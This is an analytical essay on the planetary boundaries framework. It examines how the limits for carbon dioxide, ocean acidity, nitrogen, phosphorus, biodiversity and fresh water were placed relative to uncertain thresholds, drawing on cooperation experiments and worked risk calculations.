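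Suppose each player agrees to buy 20 chips, which would bring the group's total to 200 and remove all danger. A player who buys only 19 saves €1, forgoes a 5-cent payment, and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. Cheating therefore gains the player 80 cents. If the threshold were known to be 150 and the group had agreed to buy exactly that many chips, one missing chip would trigger the catastrophe and cost the cheat €15.

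The same arithmetic predicts that cooperation can hold only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five conditions, all with an average threshold of 150.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
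| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the 145–155 condition that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the model predicted. The results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably report the same groups for those conditions.

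Barrett and Dannenberg loosely applied their model to the 2009 zone for carbon dioxide, which ran from 350 to 550 parts per million. Countries could all recognise that 350 was best but still propose a higher target, pledge too little to meet it, deliver even less, and pass 550.

These players were students who played once for small sums, with equal resources and no way to punish cheats. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a longer game at the University of Western Australia, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds and could see whether others kept their word. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold.

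Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, much better than in Magdeburg, where failure was nearly certain. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. A range of $84–156 did not help, while a range of $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, although with ten groups in each condition the improvement was not statistically significant.

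In the narrow condition, players could have guaranteed their safety by contributing $132 in total ($22 each), the safe end of the range. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, though the safe end would have cost each player $2 more. Only two of the ten groups reached $132. The choice between the middle and the safe end was close to the one that the placing rule is meant to settle.

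In the same experiment, aiming for the safe end was not the best strategy when the range was widest. Guaranteed safety then required $240, all the money the players had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the best joint plan was to contribute about $107, which left a 56% chance of catastrophe. When a zone is so wide that reaching its safe end would use up everything people are trying to protect, accepting some risk is the better choice, even for a group that cooperates perfectly.

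### Whether an agreed number can replace a known threshold

Negotiators might try to avoid the problem by agreeing to treat a number at the safe end as the threshold. The experiments suggest that agreement alone is not enough. In Magdeburg, players facing a range of 100 to 200 chips knew that 200 guaranteed safety, and 29% of them proposed that target. Others proposed less because they thought a lower target would be more credible. Even a unanimous proposal would not have removed the incentive to contribute slightly less, since everyone knew that 199 chips were almost as safe as 200. In another experiment that Dannenberg helped to run, cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities either, which is the situation that the argument for the safe end assumes.

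Similarly, governments meeting in Copenhagen in 2009 recognised the scientific view that warming should be limited to 2°C, and a year later in Cancún they were discussing 1.5°C. People who know that a limit is a judgement can always reopen it. Barrett, writing on climate treaties, argued that when countries know where the threshold is, the danger of crossing it in effect enforces their agreement. Climate Central, a news organisation, reported his view that this works only if uncertainty falls almost to zero, and that it never can.

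Countries can create a penalty themselves instead of relying on the threat of natural harm. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. If losing that trade costs a country more than it would gain by staying out, joining is in its interest as long as enough others join. The parties decide where the penalty begins, so they know that point exactly even if nobody knows where the danger begins. An agreed number is useful here because a penalty needs a definite line, and a published rule gives negotiators a reason to pick one figure over nearby ones.

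However, a penalty would enforce a limit of 50 tonnes on the lake just as well as one of 40. The case for 40 still depends on the harm that crossing the threshold would do, what people know about it, and what the farmers can afford.

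## Carbon dioxide and ocean acidity: boundaries built around a threshold

Of the nine processes, climate change is most like the imaginary lake. Evidence from the distant past gives a range for the carbon dioxide level at which the planet once changed dramatically, and Rockström and colleagues set the climate boundary at the safe end of that range, 350 parts per million (ppm). Chemists know the exact threshold for ocean acidity, the point at which seawater starts to dissolve shells, but the boundary is far from it.

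### Evidence from ancient ice sheets

Over the past 65 million years the Earth has gradually cooled. In 2008 a group led by James Hansen, who later co-authored the planetary boundaries paper, attributed most of this cooling to falling carbon dioxide. The group's data suggested that the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100.

Rockström and colleagues reasoned that if ice sheets formed as the concentration fell from 550 to 350 ppm, raising it back into that range might eventually melt some of them, and the risk would grow towards the top. They made this range the zone of uncertainty and set the boundary at 350 ppm.

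This reasoning assumes that ice melts at roughly the carbon dioxide level at which it formed. The imaginary lake had two different thresholds, turning murky at 52 tonnes of phosphorus and clearing only below 26. An ice sheet may similarly resist melting because its surface is high up, where the air is cold. If so, the ice could survive well above 450 ppm, and the boundary would be stricter than needed to preserve it.

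Other evidence in the 2009 supplement suggests that the boundary may be too lax. Antarctica's large ice sheets appeared about 34 million years ago, but those of the northern hemisphere appeared less than 10 million years ago, when the carbon dioxide concentration was lower still. If ice sheets can melt when carbon dioxide returns to the concentrations at which they formed, Greenland's ice could be at risk at a lower concentration than Antarctica's. During the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 to 130,000 years ago, the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher than today because Greenland and West Antarctica had lost much of their ice. Summer sunlight in the Arctic was about 11% stronger then, so the comparison with today is loose. But Rockström and his colleagues argued that sunlight alone could not explain the warmth, and that melting sea ice and spreading forests had amplified it.

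### Climate sensitivity and recent observations

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Models of the time gave an estimate of about 3°C, counting only fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. Hansen's group compared the last ice age with the Holocene, included slow feedbacks as well, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, and estimated about 6°C.

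If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration in ppm, the eventual warming above pre-industrial conditions is

S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

At 350 ppm, the warming is about 1°C with a sensitivity of 3°C and 1.9°C with a sensitivity of 6°C. In 2009 governments were converging on a limit of 2°C, which the world would reach at about 444 ppm with the lower sensitivity and 353 ppm with the higher one. So accepting the slow feedbacks and the 2°C limit leads to almost the same boundary, without any evidence about when ice sheets formed. The two arguments are not fully independent, though, because both rely on the work of Hansen's group.

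The case for the boundary also rested on changes already under way at 387 ppm, the concentration at the time. Summer sea ice in the Arctic was retreating fast. Greenland was losing about 150 billion tonnes of ice a year and West Antarctica about 100 billion. The subtropics had shifted four degrees of latitude towards the poles. The climate had not yet fully responded to 387 ppm, so more change was to come. These observations are good evidence that the boundary belongs below 387 ppm, but they would fit a limit of 320 or 370 just as well as 350.

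### The second control variable

Besides carbon dioxide, people add methane and nitrous oxide to the air, which also trap heat, and aerosols, many of which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Radiative forcing measures the combined effect in watts per square metre. Rockström and colleagues set its boundary at +1.0, with a zone of uncertainty up to +1.5.

The two boundaries do not quite match. The IPCC's formula for the forcing from carbon dioxide alone is

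5.35 × ln(C ÷ 278)

Carbon dioxide at its own boundary of 350 ppm produces a forcing of 1.23 watts per square metre, as the supplement acknowledges, which exceeds the forcing boundary of 1.0 by almost a quarter. A forcing of 1.0 corresponds to about 335 ppm. The mismatch is larger at the upper end of the zone, where a forcing of 1.5 corresponds to 368 ppm, but the present high-risk line for carbon dioxide, 450 ppm, corresponds to a forcing of about 2.6. This explains how climate change can be deep in the high-risk zone for forcing but short of it for carbon dioxide.

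In 2009 the difference seemed tolerable because the cooling from aerosols roughly cancelled the warming from the other gases, so the total was close to the warming from carbon dioxide alone. The authors called this relationship "fortuitous" and warned that they might have to adjust the carbon dioxide boundary if it broke down. It has since broken down, partly because cleaner air has removed some of the cooling. By the same formula, the latest reading of 426 ppm accounts for about 2.3 watts per square metre, but Globaïa gives a total of 3.1.

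The carbon dioxide boundary is still 350 ppm. If the other influences on forcing stayed as they are, keeping total forcing to 1.0 W/m² would require a carbon dioxide concentration of roughly 290 ppm, close to the pre-industrial level. In practice, methane and the other greenhouse gases would have to fall too.

### How much risk the boundary accepts

The risk accepted at 350 ppm depends on what "give or take 100" means statistically, which Rockström and colleagues did not say. The table below gives the chance that the threshold lies at or below each concentration under three possible interpretations. These figures are illustrative and do not appear in any edition of the framework.

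On a normal curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle and about 95% within two.

| Meaning of "450 ppm, give or take 100" | Risk at 350 ppm (the boundary) | Risk at 387 ppm (2009) | Risk at 426 ppm (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equally likely anywhere from 350 to 550 | 0% | 19% | 38% |
| Normal curve, 100 is one standard deviation | 16% | 26% | 41% |
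| Normal curve, 100 is two standard deviations | 2% | 10% | 32% |

At the boundary of 350 ppm, estimates of the risk of crossing the threshold range from zero to 16%, and a risk of about one in six is hard to call "very low" when the polar ice sheets are at stake. The boundary is therefore either very cautious or rather reckless, depending on a statistical detail that the paper leaves open.

The 16% is probably too high, because that curve gives a 4% chance that the threshold is below 280 ppm, and the ice sheets survived thousands of years at that level. Ruling out those values lowers the risk at 350 ppm to about 12%.

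At today's concentration of 426 ppm, the three readings of the range give similar risks, between 32% and 41%, because 426 ppm is near the middle, where all three put the risk close to one half. The choice of reading therefore matters a great deal for where to set the boundary, but much less for how worried to be now. These percentages are the chance that carbon dioxide has passed a level that would melt large ice sheets if it lasted, not the chance that an unstoppable collapse has already begun.

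### The narrower zone of 2015

The framework's 2015 update narrowed the zone to 350–450 ppm and kept the boundary at 350, when the concentration had reached 397. It cited changes already visible at that level as support for both decisions: more intense and frequent heatwaves, heavier rainfall in many regions, drought in others, and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica.

If the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere in the narrower zone, between 350 and 450 ppm, the chance that today's 426 ppm exceeds it is 76%, twice the figure for the wider zone at the same concentration. A normal curve centred on 400 ppm gives 70% if the margin of 50 ppm is one standard deviation and 85% if it is two.

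The 2009 zone was based on the history of ice sheets, whereas heatwaves and droughts helped to set the top of the 2015 zone. The new, higher percentages are therefore best understood as the chance of having passed a level that causes serious harm of some kind, and are less informative about ice sheets.

### A limit below the present level

Carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s, two decades before anyone proposed that level as the boundary. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts the latest concentration at 425.6 ppm. It has risen by more than two ppm a year since 2009, and at that rate it will pass 450 ppm in about ten years.

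A town whose lake receives 30 tonnes of phosphorus can still stop at a limit of 40, but atmospheric carbon dioxide has already passed 350 ppm. The 350 ppm boundary is most sensibly read as a level that would be safe to maintain permanently, while anything higher is safe only for a limited time, if at all. A century at 426 ppm may do much less damage to the ice sheets than a thousand years, but the framework doesn't limit how long the concentration can stay above 350 ppm.

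Interpreted this way, the boundary is a target to return to, but it gives little help in deciding how quickly to return, or whether a government that cannot get back to 350 ppm should work hard to stay below 430. The zone of uncertainty is more useful for those decisions. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 350 and 450 ppm, each additional ppm in that range raises the risk of crossing it by one percentage point, whether or not a return to 350 is still possible.

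Ending the growth in emissions would also not be enough to return to the boundary, because the concentration of carbon dioxide falls only when forests, oceans and any machines built to remove it take in more than people release.

### Allen's objection: limit the total instead

Myles Allen, a climate physicist at the University of Oxford, thought a carbon dioxide concentration was the wrong thing to limit. His *Tangible targets are critical* was one of seven expert commentaries that accompanied the *Nature Special* (2009) on planetary boundaries.

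The scientific case for his view came from a paper he had led earlier that year, *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (2009). It reported that peak warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people ever emit, and hardly at all on when they emit it. A total of one trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of it already emitted, would most likely cause 2°C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. According to REF's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, a summary for the UK's assessment of university research, later work confirmed the result for a broad range of scenarios up to 2200.

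Global Dashboard's *How to define success on climate change* compares the atmosphere to a bath, with emissions running in from the tap and forests and oceans draining some of the water. The planetary boundary limits the water level, whereas Allen wanted to limit the total amount that ever comes out of the tap. His limit is more practical because governments can subtract what they have already emitted and divide up the rest. A limit of 350 ppm gives them no such figure, especially when the concentration is already higher. The paper also argued that a limit on the total would be more robust to scientific uncertainty than one on the concentration.

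The closest thing to a reply from the framework's side came much later, when Sakschewski and colleagues compared the two climate variables with alternatives such as global temperature and the heat stored in the ocean. They saw a trade-off between a measure's usefulness for policy and how fully it reflects the planet's physical state, and concluded that no alternative could fully replace the present pair. Temperature, for example, lags behind emissions, so it would give a late warning.

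They did not discuss total emissions, but a similar defence can be made. A running total measures how much carbon dioxide people have emitted, while the concentration measures how much is in the air. If forests began to absorb less carbon, the concentration would rise faster but total emissions would not. The acidity of the sea also depends on the concentration.

Both sides have a point, because the two measures serve different purposes. Allen's quantity is better for writing a treaty, and the concentration is better for checking whether the treaty works.

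Allen's limit on total emissions would not have given people more room either. If warming rises in proportion to total emissions and people accept only a 5% chance of passing 2°C, the limit would be about 0.51 trillion tonnes, because a trillion tonnes has a 5% chance of causing more than 3.9°C. People had already emitted roughly that much by 2009, when Allen proposed the idea.

Climate scientists now routinely calculate remaining carbon budgets. The budget for 1.5°C was about 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the start of 2026, down from 500 billion at the start of 2020. But that budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, so it is far less cautious than a limit set at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty.

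### Why the ocean boundary is far from the dissolving point

When seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it forms carbonic acid, which releases hydrogen ions. These bind to carbonate, which corals and many shellfish need to make aragonite. The aragonite saturation state compares the carbonate in the water with the amount at which the mineral neither forms nor dissolves. When it falls below 1, bare aragonite dissolves.

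Rockström and colleagues gave the average aragonite saturation state of the ocean surface as 3.44 before the industrial revolution and 2.9 in 2009. The boundary, at 80% of the pre-industrial value, was 2.75, and the far end of the zone, at 70%, was 2.41. There were good reasons to set both well above the threshold of 1, though the margin seems very cautious.

The boundary for ocean acidity is set well above a saturation state of 1, the point below which shells dissolve, partly because the control variable is a global average and shells dissolve in particular places. Cold water holds more carbon dioxide, so the saturation state is between 1 and 2 in polar seas and mostly above 3.3 in the tropics. Large parts of the Arctic and Southern Oceans could fall below 1 while the average was still above 2. Harm also begins long before shells dissolve. According to evidence cited for the boundary, a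 doubling of carbon dioxide, which would bring the average down to 2.29, would slow shell and skeleton building by 10–60% in some species. Conditions for coral reefs become marginal below 3.5 and extremely marginal below 3.

The boundary is meant to keep the aragonite saturation state of polar surface waters above 1 and give most corals adequate conditions. The 80% limit, measured against the pre-industrial global average, is a "subjective value" chosen to serve both aims. The uncertainty is about what a global average implies for a particular reef or polar sea, and how much strain living things can take, not about the threshold.

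The 2015 revision noted that ocean acidity would stay within its boundary if carbon dioxide stayed within its own boundary of 350 ppm. Meeting the carbon dioxide limit would therefore make a separate limit for acidity unnecessary.

### How the ocean boundary came to be crossed

In 2025 Sakschewski and colleagues declared the ocean acidification boundary crossed for the first time. A new dataset of surface observations gave an average aragonite saturation state of 2.84 for 2024, and recent climate models gave a value of 3.57 for 1750, compared with the earlier pre-industrial estimate of 3.44. The boundary was still set at 80% of the pre-industrial value, so it rose from 2.75 to 2.86, and the ocean was now 0.02 below it.

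The ocean now counts as past its boundary because the new estimate raised that boundary by 0.11, to 2.86. A reading of 2.84 would have been safe under the old boundary of 2.75. The 2023 assessment used a slightly worse reading, 2.81, and judged the ocean to be within its boundary. The saturation state falls by about 0.1 per decade, so the ocean would have crossed the old boundary in the early 2030s, about a decade after it crossed the new one.

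This doesn't make the announcement wrong. If the ocean really started from 3.57, it has lost more than previously thought, and a boundary defined as a share of the starting point should move with it. But the old estimate of 3.44 may not have been a mistake. The 2009 paper gave no reference for it, but Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, traced it to older models that assumed 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. They also found that today's models give 3.57 for 1750 and 3.44 for 1850, because the concentration rose from about 276 to 289 ppm in between. The verdict for 2025 therefore depends on the choice of 1750 or 1850 as the pre-industrial date. Choosing 1750 is more cautious and easy to defend, since it comes before large-scale coal burning.

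The high-risk line needs a similar correction. Sakschewski and colleagues give it as 2.75 in their charts and 2.50 in their table of values. The 2.50 figure follows the original rule, since it is 70% of 3.57, while 2.75 is the old boundary. If the line is at 2.50, the ocean has only just entered the zone of increasing risk, but at 2.75 it would be near the far end of that zone within a decade.

### Uncertainty in the boundary itself

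Findlay and colleagues published their paper three months before that announcement. They pointed out that the ocean boundary had no margin of error, and they calculated one. Using the midpoint of the two pre-industrial estimates, they put the boundary at a fall of 20%, plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. The actual fall by 2020 was 17.3%, plus or minus 5.0.

Whether the global average has crossed the boundary is too close to call, although the paper's subtitle is "Another Planetary Boundary Crossed". Its results show that the global average had entered the margin of error around the boundary but had not reached the centre of that margin. If the 5.0 is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, there was about a 30% chance that the fall had already exceeded 20% by 2020. The paper's estimate of the present saturation state, 2.90, also differs from the 2.84 of Sakschewski and colleagues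 by three times the margin that decided the 2025 verdict.

The boundary is already at the safe end of its zone of uncertainty, so treating the edge of the margin as the line would add further caution. Findlay and colleagues had a better argument, that the average hides larger changes in some regions and at depth. Four of the seven ocean regions they studied had passed 20%: the Arctic (26%), the north Pacific, the Southern Ocean and, barely, the north Atlantic. So had about 40% of the ocean's surface and 61% of the ocean at a depth of 200 metres.

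They then checked the 20% limit against its two aims and found that it serves neither well. The polar seas have mostly passed 20% but are still above 1 on average, although the share of Arctic surface water below 1 has grown from about 5% to 21%. The tropical seas have not reached 20%, yet their averages have dropped below 3.5, the level at which conditions become marginal for corals. If the whole ocean lost exactly 20%, two-thirds of the tropical and subtropical surface would be marginal for reefs.

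For these reasons, Findlay and colleagues proposed a limit of 10%. It would keep the marginal share for reefs to about 28%, and the share of Arctic surface water below 1 to less than a tenth. This is safer than a 20% limit, but 57% of the habitat of polar sea butterflies, small drifting snails that many other animals eat, would still be corrosive enough to damage their shells mildly. How much damage to accept remains a judgement, as it was in 2009, but readers can now see how much harm each limit would allow.

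The Planetary Health Check has kept the limit at 20%. Findlay and colleagues suggested that focusing on the carbon dioxide that causes the acidity might make more sense than focusing on any one chemical indicator of it. Their own proposed limit of 10% roughly corresponds to 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, since the ocean first passed 10% in the 1980s, the same decade that carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm.

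## Boundaries without a known global threshold

The climate and ocean boundaries were set to avoid definite dangers, such as melting ice sheets and dissolving shells. The dangers to avoid were much less clear for nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity, fresh water and synthetic chemicals. Individual lakes, rivers and forests can tip into a different state, but nobody has shown that the whole planet does so at some level of fertiliser use or water consumption. Phosphorus may have a global threshold, but over thousands of years.

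Where no global threshold is known, the safe end of the zone has to mark where disturbance becomes dangerous, and someone has to decide which harm counts. Richardson and colleagues later described every boundary in roughly this way. They wrote that boundary positions "do not demarcate or predict singular threshold shifts", but mark the level at which further disturbance could start to change the planet as a whole.

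The table compares the first boundaries, which Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, with those in the 2025 Health Check by Sakschewski and colleagues. The figures in brackets are the far ends of the zones of uncertainty.

| Process | 2009 | 2025 | What the safe end now marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (million tonnes fixed a year) | 35 (about 49) | 62 (82) | The strictest standard for clean water |
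| Phosphorus | 10 times the natural flow to the sea (100 times) | 6.2 million tonnes a year on cropland (11.2) | Widespread pollution of lakes and rivers |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 (100) | 10 (100) | Ten times the natural rate |
| Plant growth taken by people | no boundary | 10% (20%) | A judgement from damage already visible |
| Fresh water | 4,000 cubic kilometres consumed a year (6,000) | Disturbed streamflow on 12.9% of land, disturbed soil moisture on 12.4% (50% for each) | The upper edge of pre-industrial variation |
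| Novel entities | no boundary | 0% of synthetic chemicals untested (none) | No untested chemicals |

### Nitrogen

Plants cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air until something "fixes" it, or turns it into more reactive compounds. Bacteria have always done this, but by 2009 people were also fixing about 150 million tonnes a year: 80 in factories, mostly for fertiliser; 40 by growing beans and other legumes, whose roots house such bacteria; 20 by burning fossil fuels; and 10 by burning vegetation. Much of this nitrogen ends up in rivers and coastal seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen that fish need.

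Rockström and colleagues compared human nitrogen fixation to a giant valve that people should turn down to 35 million tonnes a year. They explained this first guess in two ways. The text describes it as about a quarter of what people were fixing at the time, while the table of boundaries describes it as about a quarter of what land ecosystems fix naturally. The discrepancy appears in both the manuscript and the published article. Both explanations are roughly right because the two quantities were close. People were fixing 150 million tonnes a year, a quarter of which is 37.5 million, and the table implies a natural rate of about 140 million.

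The choice between the two still matters, because a quarter of the natural rate limits how far people may depart from undisturbed conditions, as the framework requires. A quarter of the current human rate only means a three-quarters cut from whatever that rate happens to be, so applying it to today's 165 million tonnes would give a laxer limit of 41 million. The zone of 25% to 35% appears in the table, so it is presumably a share of the natural rate and runs from 35 to about 49 million tonnes.

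On either explanation, the limit was not tied to a particular harm. The stated reason for choosing 35 million tonnes was that it would greatly reduce the pressure on land and water. That is surely true, but it is also true of 50 million. The limit was set as a fraction, without an estimate of where danger begins.

For the 2015 revision, Steffen and his co-authors took their boundary from an analysis led by one of them, Wim de Vries of Wageningen in the Netherlands. De Vries estimated how much nitrogen rivers and lakes could receive before algae took over, and from that calculated how much people could fix. The strictest water-quality standard gave 62 million tonnes, and the zone of uncertainty runs up to 82 million. The limit rose because it was now based on an estimate of harm instead of a guess, not because the group was less cautious.

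The nitrogen boundary follows the same placing rule, but its zone of uncertainty does not mean quite the same thing. The width of the carbon dioxide zone reflects uncertainty about when ice sheets melt, while much of the width of the nitrogen zone reflects how clean people want their water to be. Two ecologists who agreed on every fact about rivers could still disagree over whether to stop at 62 or 82 million tonnes, and choosing the safe end favors the one who wants cleaner water.

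The 2015 paper also checked the nitrogen boundary against the phosphorus boundary. Crops contain on average 11.8 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus. Multiplying the phosphorus boundary of 6.2 million tonnes by 11.8 gives a nitrogen boundary of 73 million tonnes, and dividing the nitrogen boundary of 62 million tonnes by 11.8 gives a phosphorus boundary of 5.3 million tonnes. The paper took the small differences as a sign that its approach was consistent. The check shows that farmers could respect both limits without depriving their crops of one nutrient, but it is little evidence that the limits are safe, because limits twice as high would pass equally well.

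A single global figure also fits nitrogen badly. Most of the excess comes from a few farming regions that use a great deal of fertiliser, while soils elsewhere have too little. "Planetary boundaries: Guiding human development on a changing planet" (2015) suggests that moving fertiliser to the poorer soils could both raise harvests and reduce pollution, and that the boundary itself might be higher if farmers spread nitrogen ideally. The safe total therefore depends on where the nitrogen goes, and 60 million tonnes concentrated in a few river basins could do more damage than 80 million spread thinly.

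### Phosphorus

One possible planetary threshold for phosphorus is the loss of oxygen from much of the deep ocean. This happened at times in the distant past and may explain some mass extinctions of marine life. Phosphorus washing off the land feeds plankton, and when plankton die and sink, their decay uses up oxygen. Seafloor mud without oxygen releases more of its phosphorus, which feeds more plankton. Like the imaginary lake, the ocean may have two stable states.

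Modelling suggests that a sustained inflow 20% above the natural rate could have been enough to trigger these events. The natural rate is about 1.1 million tonnes a year, so the increase needed would be about 225,000 tonnes a year. In 2000 people were adding about 9 million tonnes, 40 times that amount.

Rockström and colleagues nevertheless set the boundary at ten times the natural rate, with a zone of uncertainty up to 100 times. They acknowledged that this was above the proposed trigger and justified it by how slowly the ocean responds. Even at human-driven rates of inflow, phosphorus in the sea would take about 10,000 years to double, and they put a planetary loss of oxygen more than 1,000 years away. They modelled 1,000 years of inflow at ten times the natural rate. The share of the ocean without oxygen kept rising for another 1,000 years after the inflow returned to normal, but the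 ocean never lost all its oxygen. They also estimated that the world's phosphate rock could not support such an inflow for longer than 1,000 years.

A phosphorus boundary of ten times the natural rate is not at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty by the standard that the same authors applied to carbon dioxide. People could keep carbon dioxide at the limit of 350 parts per million indefinitely without melting the ice sheets. Ice sheets also respond slowly, but nobody raised the climate boundary for that reason. The same standard would put the phosphorus boundary no higher than 1.2 times the natural rate, far below what people were already adding. For phosphorus, the authors in effect replaced the level that would eventually tip the ocean with the level that would tip it within the period they cared about.

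There are fair reasons for treating the two cases differently. An ice sheet that has begun to melt can flood coasts within centuries, and people cannot mine phosphorus for 10,000 years if the rock runs out in 1,000. But then the shortage of rock protects the ocean at least as much as the boundary does. It also makes the far end of the zone of uncertainty hard to take seriously, because at 100 times the natural rate, reserves of 20 billion tonnes would last less than 200 years.

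The stronger objection is that phosphorus and nitrogen have already caused loss of oxygen in coastal waters such as the Baltic. The researchers who set the boundary expected an inflow of ten times the natural rate to spread such dead zones through some coastal and shelf seas. They admitted that the problem was partly deciding what counts as harmful. Their boundary was cautious only for the ocean as a whole.

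The 2015 revision kept the ocean limit, now expressed as 11 million tonnes a year, and added one for lakes and rivers. The new limit allows farmers to spread 6.2 million tonnes of mined phosphorus a year on land from which it can wash away. It was based on an analysis by two of the co-authors, Stephen Carpenter and Elena Bennett. Farmers were then using 14.2 million tonnes, more than twice the new limit, whereas the 2009 authors had judged the flow to the sea to be just inside theirs. The summary of the 2025 Health Check uses the cropland figure. The cropland limit is much closer to a true safe end because it is meant to protect lakes and rivers, not because estimates of when the ocean loses its oxygen had changed.

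### Species loss

Rockström and colleagues included biodiversity because of what living things do for the rest of the Earth system. Forests store carbon, for example, and varied ecosystems recover better from shocks. They concluded that scientists could not yet measure this role for the planet as a whole, so they used the extinction rate as a stand-in.

Fossil evidence suggests that between 0.1 and 1 in every million species normally die out each year. The boundary is set at 10, and the zone of uncertainty ends at 100, where high risk begins. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 million plant and animal species, which would make the natural rate at most about 8 extinctions a year, the boundary 80 and the high-risk line 800. They put the present rate above 100 per million species a year.

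No study showed that trouble begins at 10 extinctions per million species a year. The boundary was set there on the reasoning that a safe rate should be within a factor of ten of the natural one, and ecologists still disagree about whether biodiversity has a global tipping point at all. "Planetary boundaries: Guiding human development on a changing planet" (2015) argues that, in principle, people should not destroy diversity faster than evolution replaces it. Since nobody knows the rate of replacement, the paper starts instead from a natural extinction rate of about 1 per million species a year and adds a large allowance for uncertainty, which, oddly, raises the boundary to 10.

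This reverses the placing rule. The imaginary lake's boundary falls from 40 tonnes to 20 when ecologists know less about it, but the 2015 paper raised the extinction limit tenfold when little was known about extinctions. It argued that the Earth can tolerate more extinctions than normal for a time, though it acknowledged that the level and kinds of loss that would cause abrupt change were unknown. A strict reading of the rule would put the boundary near 1. The difference has no practical effect while the actual rate is over 100, but it would matter to a government that had brought the rate down to 5 and wanted to know whether it could stop.

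A limit on the extinction rate also allows permanent losses to add up. A world that stayed exactly at the boundary would lose 1% of its species in 1,000 years, and one at the high-risk line would lose almost 10%. The rate lags behind ecological damage and counts every species equally, although losing corals, kelp or top predators does far more harm than losing most others. The 2015 and 2023 papers kept the measure despite these known weaknesses because there were no global data for a better one.

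### From intact populations to plant growth

The 2015 paper added the Biodiversity Intactness Index as a closer measure of how ecosystems function. The index compares the present abundance of plants and animals with their abundance before industrialisation, which counts as 100%. The zone of uncertainty was wide, from the boundary at 90% down to 30%, because there was little evidence of how the index relates to the functioning of the planet.

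At that point researchers had applied the index only to southern Africa, where it averaged 84% and ranged from 69% to 91% across seven countries. The average was past the 90% boundary, but the zone of uncertainty is so wide that this crossing is hard to interpret. If the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere between 90% and 30%, the chance that 84% is beyond it is only one in ten.

Richardson and her co-authors dropped the index in 2023. They objected that nobody could connect it to the flows of energy and materials that shape the planet, that it relied on experts' estimates of how abundant species used to be, and that this past abundance was unknown for many regions, including the oceans.

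They replaced it with the share of plant growth that people take or prevent. Plants turn sunlight into living matter, and what is left after they meet their own needs feeds nearly everything else. Scientists call this remainder net primary production and measure it in tonnes of carbon. Before industrialisation, land plants produced about 55.9 billion tonnes a year, a figure that had hardly changed for thousands of years. People take some by harvesting crops, timber and fodder, and prevent some by replacing forests with less productive fields. In 2020 the two together came to 16.8 billion tonnes, or 30% of the pre-industrial total.

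Most indicators of the state of the living world had declined badly in recent decades, so Richardson and colleagues inferred that 30% was well past any cautious limit and probably already in the high-risk zone. Working backwards from that figure, they "provisionally" put the boundary at 10% and the high-risk line at 20%. The inference that 30% is too much is reasonable, but it would equally support a boundary of 15% and a high-risk line of 25%. As a check, they noted that the world passed 10% in the late nineteenth century, when land clearing was already strongly affecting species and causing concern.

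Richardson and her co-authors also had to decide which total to measure the percentage against. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes plants grow faster, so without farming and forestry, land plants would have produced about 71.4 billion tonnes a year by 2020. Measured against that total, people take 23.5% instead of 30%. They chose the older, smaller total because the extra growth absorbs carbon dioxide and slows warming, and they thought people should protect it rather than harvest it. Their argument is good, and the smaller total also makes the limit stricter.

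Returning to 10% would require an enormous cut in what people take, from 16.8 to 5.6 billion tonnes, a level last seen when the world had about one and a half billion people. There is some encouragement in the fact that the share people take rose by only half between 1950 and 2020, while the population tripled. Richardson and her co-authors expected future societies to meet more of their needs by growing more than the pre-industrial total. Even so, the premise that people can manage to stay at the safe end looks weakest for this boundary.

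### Fresh water

The 2009 limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year applied to the water people consume from rivers, lakes and groundwater, meaning the water that evaporates or ends up in crops and products. It excluded water that people withdraw and then return, such as most of the water that cools power stations. In 2009 consumption was about 2,600 cubic kilometres.

Rockström and colleagues set the freshwater boundary at 4,000 cubic kilometres of consumption a year. One reason they gave was that the world runs short of water when withdrawals exceed 5,000 to 6,000. At the time, people withdrew about 4,000 and consumed 2,600. At that ratio, consuming 4,000 would mean withdrawing about 6,150, which is past the point of scarcity. The boundary also rested on a separate assessment of when ecosystems and rainfall patterns might collapse, but on the scarcity evidence, 4,000 looks closer to the dangerous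 end of the zone of uncertainty than the safe one.

They presented the limit as a first attempt, with consumption from rivers standing in for water flows that are harder to limit. Much of the water that matters never reaches a river. It sits in the soil, passes through plants and returns to the air, where it becomes rain somewhere else. If too little rises from the Amazon, the forest could dry into savannah.

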